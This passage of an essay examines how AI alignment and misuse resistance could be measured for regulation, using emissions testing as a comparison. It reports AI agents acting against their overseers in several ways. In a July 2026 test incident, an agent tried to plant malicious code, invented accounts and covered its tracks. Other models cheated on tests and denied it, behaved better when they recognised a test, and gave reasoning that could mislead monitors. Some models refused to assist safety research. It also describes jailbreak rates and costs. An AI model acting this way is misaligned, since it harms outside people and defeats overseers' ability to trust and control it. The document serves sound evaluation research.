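Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposes a unit with a regulatory limit already attached. A tester puts the same prompt to a model 100 times. A second, smaller model sorts the responses into five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, rightly refused, wrongly refused, and off-topic. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares in each class, the ethical entropy is

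S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

This is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, again measured in nats. It is zero if every response falls into the same class and has a maximum of about 1.61 if the responses are spread evenly over all five classes. Fadli suggests that regulators set a ceiling of 0.2.

A model that gives good answers 95% of the time and misaligned ones 5% of the time scores 0.199 and just passes. Swapping those percentages gives the same result, because the formula depends only on the proportions, not on which answers are good. A model that always gives misaligned answers scores zero, the best possible score. A model that splits its responses to a borderline request evenly between a good answer and a justified refusal scores 0.69 and fails.

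Fadli reports average scores of 0.70 for less-aligned models and 0.12 for models with more safety training, across four families. Two of the families had no untrained version available, so Fadli used older or less safety-trained models instead. The sorting model's labels matched human labels 94.2% of the time. If it misclassified 5.8% of the responses from a perfectly consistent model, those errors alone would raise that model's score to at least 0.22, which is over the ceiling.

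The study also reports that less-aligned models drift upwards by 0.013 nats at each step of a simulated 1,000-step conversation. At that rate S would reach its mathematical maximum in about 124 steps, so the rate cannot hold for the whole run. Fadli proposes that regulators require at least 0.01 nats per step of "alignment work", the drift that safety training prevents. A model with no tendency to drift would fail this requirement, because its safety training would have no drift to prevent.

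The table sets both proposals against the five requirements.

| Requirement | Alignment Quality Index | Ethical entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined quantity | Exact formula, but the same score can mean different things in different models | Exact formula, but for inconsistency, not misalignment |
| Repeatable procedure | Possible with fixed prompts, layer weights and rescaling | Possible with a fixed sorting model, whose errors are large next to the ceiling |
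| Known link to harm | Rough agreement with AI judges on one family of models | None, since constant misbehaviour scores zero |
| Outside verification that holds beyond the test | Needs access to the model's internals, and hidden misalignment can evade it | Outsiders can run it, but a model may behave differently in use |
| Room to tighten | No common scale on which to set a limit | A lower score is not always better |

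Borah and colleagues acknowledge several of these faults in their own index, including the lack of a common scale and the possibility of evasion.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a test closer in form to an emissions test. A computer simulates many possible futures in which an AI system makes decisions, and counts how often the system breaks a stated rule. It also averages the losses in the worst runs. The system may act only if both figures are below limits chosen by the institution responsible for it. This at least measures something people want less of, and it accounts for rare disasters. But the result depends on which futures the designers simulate and how they value the outcomes. Exhaust figures similarly depended on Los Angeles traffic, but engineers could drive out and check the traffic.

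### Cars also behave differently outside the test

The formal argument also applies to cars. A Volkswagen with a defeat device and a compliant diesel could produce the same laboratory figure, and no analysis of that figure would have distinguished them. Measuring emissions on the road revealed the difference, and people can observe AI models in use in much the same way.

This is a good answer for misbehaviour that is frequent and visible, but it becomes weaker as the range of conditions grows. A car's emissions depend on a fairly short list of physical conditions, such as speed, load and temperature. Software can make emissions jump at some threshold, but a road test that covers a broad range of conditions is still good evidence of emissions in general driving. A model's input can be any text, and a few words may be enough to change its behaviour, as in Santos-Grueiro's example.

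Road testing also depends on excess emissions still being measurable afterwards. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems after release, but they warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them.

### Pollution had no unit until someone built one

Engineers in the 1960s had to build the test that measured emissions in grams per mile, but chemists could already weigh the substance they were measuring.

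Psychology is a better precedent than emissions regulation, because psychologists also have no physical substance to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points to the "Big Five" personality traits, which rest on a long record of research into whether the questionnaires measure what they should. It argues that AI researchers could apply the same formal models to benchmarks. So the lack of a physical quantity does not make a unit for alignment impossible.

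A unit for alignment is slower to establish than one for a human trait, and easier to doubt. People are similar enough that a questionnaire developed with one group is often informative about another. But developers replace their AI models every few months, and the same score may mean different things in different designs. Job applicants can also adjust their answers to a personality test to look better, and a model being tested for a licence would be in a similar position.

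Perrier mentions colour, which once seemed to be purely a quality. Scientists can now describe it by its spectrum because they found out what light was. Interpretability research might make a similar discovery about alignment, and a unit based on that discovery would be much stronger than one a committee had merely agreed on.

### A good proxy may be enough

Grams of pollutant are only a proxy for illness, but separate evidence shows that fewer grams mean less illness. An AI regulator could reasonably use a proxy too, so alignment itself might not need a unit.

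AI proxies mostly lack this separate evidence. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a model's score for toxic language need not halve the harm it does. As one improvement, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common in real conversations. By their formula, for every 100,000 queries, the model would answer about 1 self-harm request and about 900 requests for sexual content, a far larger gap than the difference in refusal rates. (They print a lower figure for sexual content, but their own inputs give 900.)

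Even the adjusted figure is a count of answers rather than of the injuries they lead to. For everyday harms, researchers could in time collect the data to link the two, as they did with air pollution. For a model that escapes human control, there are no past cases from which to estimate that link, and collecting them would require letting such escapes happen.

Großmann gives a different reply to the idea that approximate alignment is good enough, arguing that rare failures add up. A failure rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 failures in a billion uses. That alone is a reason to make a limit strict rather than to reject limits, since cars are also harmful largely because there are so many of them. An average works as a limit for exhaust because the damage accumulates. But a single AI failure could do more harm than all the minor ones together if the model had enough power or the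 failure spread to other systems, and an average failure rate would barely reflect it.

A proxy is therefore most likely to work for misbehaviour that is common, visible and limited in its effects, such as an AI agent opening files that its user told it to leave alone. Inspectors could count such cases in a test and again in ordinary use, and investigate if the figure for ordinary use was much higher.

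## Counting misbehaviour in fixed tests

The closest equivalent to a driving cycle for an AI model is a fixed set of situations in which it could misbehave. Testers run the model in each one, count the runs in which it does something wrong, and divide by the total number of runs. The resulting percentage has a plain meaning, unlike the Alignment Quality Index or ethical entropy.

Developers publish such percentages in system cards, the long documents released with new models, and outside evaluators publish others. To count sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, a tester can ask a factual question, have a simulated user object to the correct answer, and record whether the model abandons it. To count sabotage, the tester gives the model a task it might have a reason to spoil. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier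 models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two models from the developer Anthropic frequently refused to take part. Testers have to decide beforehand whether to count refusals, which are hardly sabotage because they are open, but which also leave the lab without the research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind that study, tests frontier models before and after release. It describes testing whether a model will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than testing what the model can do. One successful run is enough to prove that a model can break into a network, but a model that never does so in testing might still do it later, however many runs the test includes.

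### An incident in July 2026

Last summer, UK AISI got an unplanned count of misbehaviour from a cybersecurity challenge in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because they wanted to see the most that the models could do.

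On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, a type of supply-chain attack. It had also invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

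Staff stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed all 122 runs. They found 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 had taken 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
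| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

Even that range assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Dynamometer tests don't have this problem, because one car's behaviour doesn't affect the next car's.

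The figure also depended on how staff had set up the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it look as if the agent had to leave the permitted area to succeed. AISI adds that this does not fully explain the misbehaviour, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Staff also had not told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

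### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

AISI's original challenge measured hacking skill, so its researchers then built a test for the misbehaviour itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works.

An automated process first writes 100 detailed scenarios. Each gives the tested model a hacking challenge with a stated target and opens with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Models on long tasks often work from such summaries because they can hold only a limited amount of text at once.

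The tested model then issues commands. A second model, Anthropic's Opus 5, uses a version of an auditing tool called Petri to invent a realistic response to each one, and no command reaches a real computer. This continues until the run reaches its length limit.

Opus 5 also grades the transcripts. It records how far the tested model went through five stages, from looking into an outsider unconnected to the challenge to trying to deliver malicious code to that outsider. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times, depending on the model. The table shows the share of runs that reached the last stage and the main reason for stopping earlier found in each model's written reasoning.

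| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
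| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This looks much like a table of emissions results. Anyone with access to the models and the scenarios could repeat the test, a lower figure is better, and the differences between models are large.

But the two zeros at the bottom probably have different causes. Judging by its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered an attack wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so because an attack looked unlikely to work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that hold back for the second reason might attack more often in settings where attacking is easier.

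The figures also depend on which stage counts as a failure. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its runs, but it created a fake identity in 27% of them. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs filled the available space and ended early, so it might have gone further with more room.

The 60% figure comes from scenarios that put a model in the middle of a difficult hacking task at which it has already failed. Most users never do that, so the figure is also not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. A general rate would need a denominator that covers ordinary use, and the choice of denominator can change the rate enormously.

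Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate can depend on which transcripts are counted. To find cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access. It found three incidents. Transcripts missed by that scan contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. The rate is about 1 in 47,000 by the first scan and 1 in 120 million by the last. Both are correct, but most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A legal limit would have to define what counts as an opportunity, just as the exhaust test had to define a mile.

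### How much a clean record proves

A developer with a clean record will want to know how low a failure rate it has demonstrated. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the one for which

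(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without misbehaving, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean runs. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model used 10 million times would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more runs.

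Halving the limit doubles the number of clean runs required, so a limit of 1 in 2,000 requires 6,000. American regulators have cut the combined limit on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by a factor of about 400 since 1973. They needed more sensitive instruments, but they did not have to drive each car 400 times as far. Cutting an AI limit of 1 in 1,000 by the same factor would increase the test from 3,000 runs to 1.2 million.

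In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs and GPT-5.5 had 500, so the rule gives ceilings of 1% and 0.6%. Both are probably too low, because the researchers ran the same 100 scenarios several times and a model may well react the same way to the same scenario. If it always did, each model would have had only 100 independent trials, and both ceilings would be 3%. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 runs. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so its ceiling is 1.6%, and this test is not enough to conclude that it is worse than Opus 5.5.

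A rule that required zero failures would also reject some good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a developer would have to reduce the true failure rate to about 1 in 58,000. Carmakers face a milder version of this problem when they aim below the limit to allow for variation between tests.

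A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. If the regulator ran 10,500 trials and allowed up to five failures, a model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would still pass only 5% of the time. A model that fails once in 4,000 runs would pass about 95% of the time, so a developer would need a model four times better than the limit instead of 58 times better. This test would require three and a half times as many runs.

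The regulator would also have to count every attempt. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a developer that ran the whole test 14 times without telling the regulator would have about an even chance of getting at least one pass to submit.

This arithmetic applies only to the situations in the test. In the 1992 driving survey, people spent nearly 13% of their time at combinations of speed and acceleration that the city cycle left out. If the same share of an AI model's use fell outside its tests, 3,000 clean runs would put the ceiling on the misbehaviour rate at 0.1% for the 87% of use that the tests covered, but would provide no information about the other 13%. The ceiling for all use would be just over 13%, and more runs of the same test would barely lower it.

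The assumption that a model behaves about as well in new situations as in the test needs its own evidence, which more trials of the same test do not provide. The EPA got that kind of evidence for cars by fitting them with instruments and recording how people drove.

### Wording

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. AISI's replays of the July incident show this clearly because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

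They took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and removed language that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

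With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs (12%), although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

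The clarifications affected Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions, so a test that only asked it about right and wrong would have shown steady improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of gap in five other models, all of which often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result also depended on the wording, since a clear gap remained in only three of the six models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

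Asking a model afterwards what it did is no more reliable. The week before the incident, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported another set of AISI tests in which all five models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it. A standard for misbehaviour would therefore have to count actions, and testing actions takes much longer than testing answers.

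### Repetition

A single run of each scenario can also make a model look more dependable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the average fell to 86%. The drop came from inconsistency, since the same models could solve every group at least some of the time.

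The exam measures competence, and its writers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary work. But the same arithmetic applies to misbehaviour. If an agent breaks a rule in 3% of tasks, at random, and does 20 tasks a day, it has a 46% chance of breaking at least one rule on any given day. A legal limit could reasonably be set per task or per day of work, but the law would have to specify which.

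### Graders

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of long transcripts, so testers usually have another model grade them. These graders can be about as accurate as people. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave in social situations, a model grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on about 90% of the items checked, roughly as often as the humans agreed with one another. When the grader scored 273 episodes again, it reached the same result every time, but a grader this consistent will also make the same mistakes each time.

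A grader with a 10% error rate is tolerable when misbehaviour is common, but its errors dominate the count when misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and the grader misjudges 10% of both good and bad runs, it flags nine of the bad runs and 99 of the good ones. The measured rate is then 10.8%, while the true rate is 1%.

People can read the 108 flagged transcripts and throw out the false alarms, but they will not see the bad run that the grader passed, because it is among the 892 they don't read. If a grader catches a share b of the bad runs, a clean result over n runs puts a ceiling of 3/(bn) on the failure rate instead of 3/n. A grader that misses half of the bad runs doubles the ceiling, so after 3,000 apparently clean runs it is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

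That formula assumes the grader misses bad runs at random, and it probably doesn't. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons for thinking so, such as that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task. A grader that reads such reasoning may accept it, and would then be most likely to miss the runs where the model had the most convincing excuse. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

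A human reader can make the opposite mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes at first thinking that a grader was wrongly accusing an Anthropic model of cheating on programming tasks, because the model's account of its work seemed so honest. The grader was right, because the model had reported numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference was enough to change what the program did.

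In AISI's tests, Opus 5 wrote the simulated world's responses, graded the transcripts, and was one of the eight models tested, with a rate of 1%. Nothing suggests that it favoured itself, but an emissions regulator would be unlikely to let a manufacturer calibrate the analysers used to test its own cars. A regulator of AI models would want people and another developer's model to grade a sample of the transcripts as a check.

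### When safety scores followed capability

An older criticism was that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by making a bigger model and advertise the rise as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

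For example, if a truthfulness test consists of factual questions, a model with more factual knowledge will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest.

In AISI's tests of conduct in long tasks, by contrast, misbehaviour at first became more common as models improved. The rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. This may be partly because weaker models gave up when they met practical obstacles.

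Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that they match or exceed Mythos 5 overall on the company's hacking tests. Yet Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Because this rate fell so far without a drop in capability, it measures something other than capability.

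Anthropic may have improved the model's alignment in the meantime, which would be the obvious explanation for the fall. But capability could still explain it in another way, because a more capable model may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

### Models that recognise the test

In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment. The later Anthropic models wrote this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Even Mythos 5 may have been able to recognise the tests more often than its written reasoning shows. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

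A test can also overcount misbehaviour, because a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may attack people it would have left alone in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its misbehaviour rate of 32% may be higher than it would be on the real internet. A single test can both overcount and undercount, and there is no formula for calculating the net error.

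Discarding every run in which a model calls its surroundings fake would be a mistake, because the model may be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a persona, but he was a real person. In 12% of its answers about him in the later experiments, it cited the system clock's year, 2026, as a sign that everything was staged, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

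The most direct way to find out how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. In November, peralice ran Anthropic's newest general model, Fable 5.2, in a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
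| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model, but it cut the newer one's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. A regulator whose test happened to contain a similar clue would have recorded only the lower rate. Even 34% may underestimate how often the model ordinarily cheats, because the model may sometimes have recognised the honeypot without the line.

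This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but other results in the same post are consistent with it. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet Fable 5.2 exploited accidental scoring flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, so its low honeypot score may partly reflect skill at spotting traps. A car with a defeat device similarly does better in the laboratory because it detects the test, though nobody seems to have designed this behaviour into the model.

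Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method the company used for Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for vetted users. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

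As cheema points out, the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed in those cases. The 43% figure would hardly matter if awareness only made the model more careful about formatting, but if awareness suppressed misbehaviour, the audit's other results would be too favourable by an unknown amount.

Developers already allow for this uncertainty, but in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the summer's incidents, the company's September system card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". No published formula connects that rating to a misbehaviour rate, so an outsider cannot calculate how many more failures would have raised it to "moderate".

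The gap between the two columns of peralice's table is itself a metric, and it is fairly easy to obtain. A tester can run the same scenarios with and without a clue that the model is being watched and report the difference, which should be close to zero if the model behaves the same either way. Anthropic already asks for that consistency in the published principles for its models. However, a developer could train a model to ignore one particular sentence while it still reacted to many subtler signs, so the tester would have to keep changing the clue and not announce it in advance.

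## Measuring resistance to misuse and harm in deployment

Resistance to misuse is one of the easier AI safety properties to measure because a tester posing as a criminal sends the same kind of request that a real one would. If the tester gets a useful answer, a criminal could get it too. A model that recognises a test may hide what it would do on its own, but this matters less when testing whether it would help a criminal.

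### How often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in bypassing a model's safeguards. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and putting separate filters on its inputs and outputs. For example, testers ask for help with a chemical weapon in ways designed to bypass the safeguards. A person or another model then judges whether the reply would have been useful.

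Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, lists this rate for 54 models. In its reports from mid-November 2026, attacks meant to elicit help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

These rates are for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once at a 1.4% success rate, and a 95% chance at 5.7%. In practice, attackers improve their odds by learning from failed attempts, though developers may close an account after several suspicious requests.

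Differences in the number of attempts can therefore reverse a comparison. A model with an attack success rate of 40% within 50 attempts would look far worse than one with a rate of 1.4% for one attempt, but by this arithmetic it would be slightly safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing unlike quantities or on measurements with low validity. A regulator using the rate as a limit would have to specify the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the rule for judging replies.

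*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a draft test that scores a system's safety on ordinary requests and again under attack, using the same criteria, and compares the two scores. A system that answered 40% of harmful requests without an attack and 45% under attack would have a smaller gap than one that went from 1% to 10%, even though it answered more harmful requests in both cases. A limit should therefore apply to the rate under attack. MLCommons designed the framework to support compliance documents, but the draft version mainly checks the method.

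A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for resisting misuse. Emissions tests don't have this problem, because the car has to complete the drive to pass. An AI limit would also need to count the harmless requests that the model refuses. In a post about its Fable 5 model, Anthropic says it gave the hacking filters a larger "safety margin" than before, so they block more harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones.

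### Hours and dollars

Testers can also report how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many harmful requests. The UK government reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same ratio for two models released six months apart, but only for certain kinds of request. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. In spring 2026 its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

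The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely, even within one generation of models. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, the latest models from some developers take about 30 minutes to break, while others take about five hours. Some requests that developers have worked less hard to block take only about ten minutes. Each kind of misuse would therefore need its own limit.

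Expert hours are also a poor unit because experts differ and their tools improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could sharply reduce the hours a person needs to break a model, even if the model hasn't changed. EPA's laboratory dealt with a similar problem by running the same "repeatable car" at each of its test sites. A regulator could have every team attack the same reference model first, then report how much longer the new model took to break.

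For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking. Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known attacks automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. The estimate is for an attacker using this toolkit.

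| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

A fixed toolkit makes the test easier to repeat than one that relies on experts, but its figures reflect a low-effort attacker. For some models, testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks with an expert's help. The two highest figures are also lower bounds. To show that a model would cost $140,000 to break, testers would need a search roughly ten times as large, just as halving a limit on misbehaviour doubles the number of clean runs required. The standard can be made stricter, but each step makes the test more expensive.

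Differences between models matter because attackers can choose which one to use. Averaging across a manufacturer's cars works for emissions because the exhaust mixes in the same air, but it would not work for safeguards. If three equally capable models cost $14,000 to break and a fourth costs $58, an attacker will use the fourth. A limit would have to apply to every model with the dangerous ability.

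EPA publishes its driving cycles, but a misuse test needs some secrecy, because a developer that knew the exact attacks could block those and little else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. A developer therefore cannot run the whole test before submitting a model, and may not be able to find out why the model failed. The judges who rejected the air-bag dummy in 1972 might have objected to such a test. A regulator could publish the types of attack and the scoring rules and keep only the individual prompts secret.

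Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help, much as the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagens, but doing so may break the developer's terms of use. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing their findings, and developers with an incentive to play down reported flaws. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he has an interest in better access. A law could remove both obstacles fairly easily.

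The link to harm is weaker, because a jailbreak that gets a model to repeat a library book counts as one success, as does one that helps an expert attack a power station. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks used in hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

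On Anthropic's scale, the same behaviour can score differently at different times. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but a legal limit based on it would loosen as public tools improved. Emissions limits don't loosen this way because they are set in fixed units, such as grams of nitrogen oxides.

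### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than with their existing tools alone. Researchers can measure it with a randomised controlled trial, the method used to test medicines, by giving AI to a random half of the participants and checking whether that half does better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory.

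The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

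The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. The table compares that share with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the tasks without AI and four with it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times its level without AI. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

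Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference just missed statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

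Suppose the law allowed a model to raise novices' success rate by at most half. This trial could not determine whether the 2025 models complied, because a ratio of 1.5 is well inside the range. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. A stricter limit would require even larger trials.

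Such trials are also too slow to repeat for every model. The 153 participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, and the researchers added them. The paper appeared six months after the last session. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, while Gray Swan's tracker already covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because better tools and more practice could increase the effect. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

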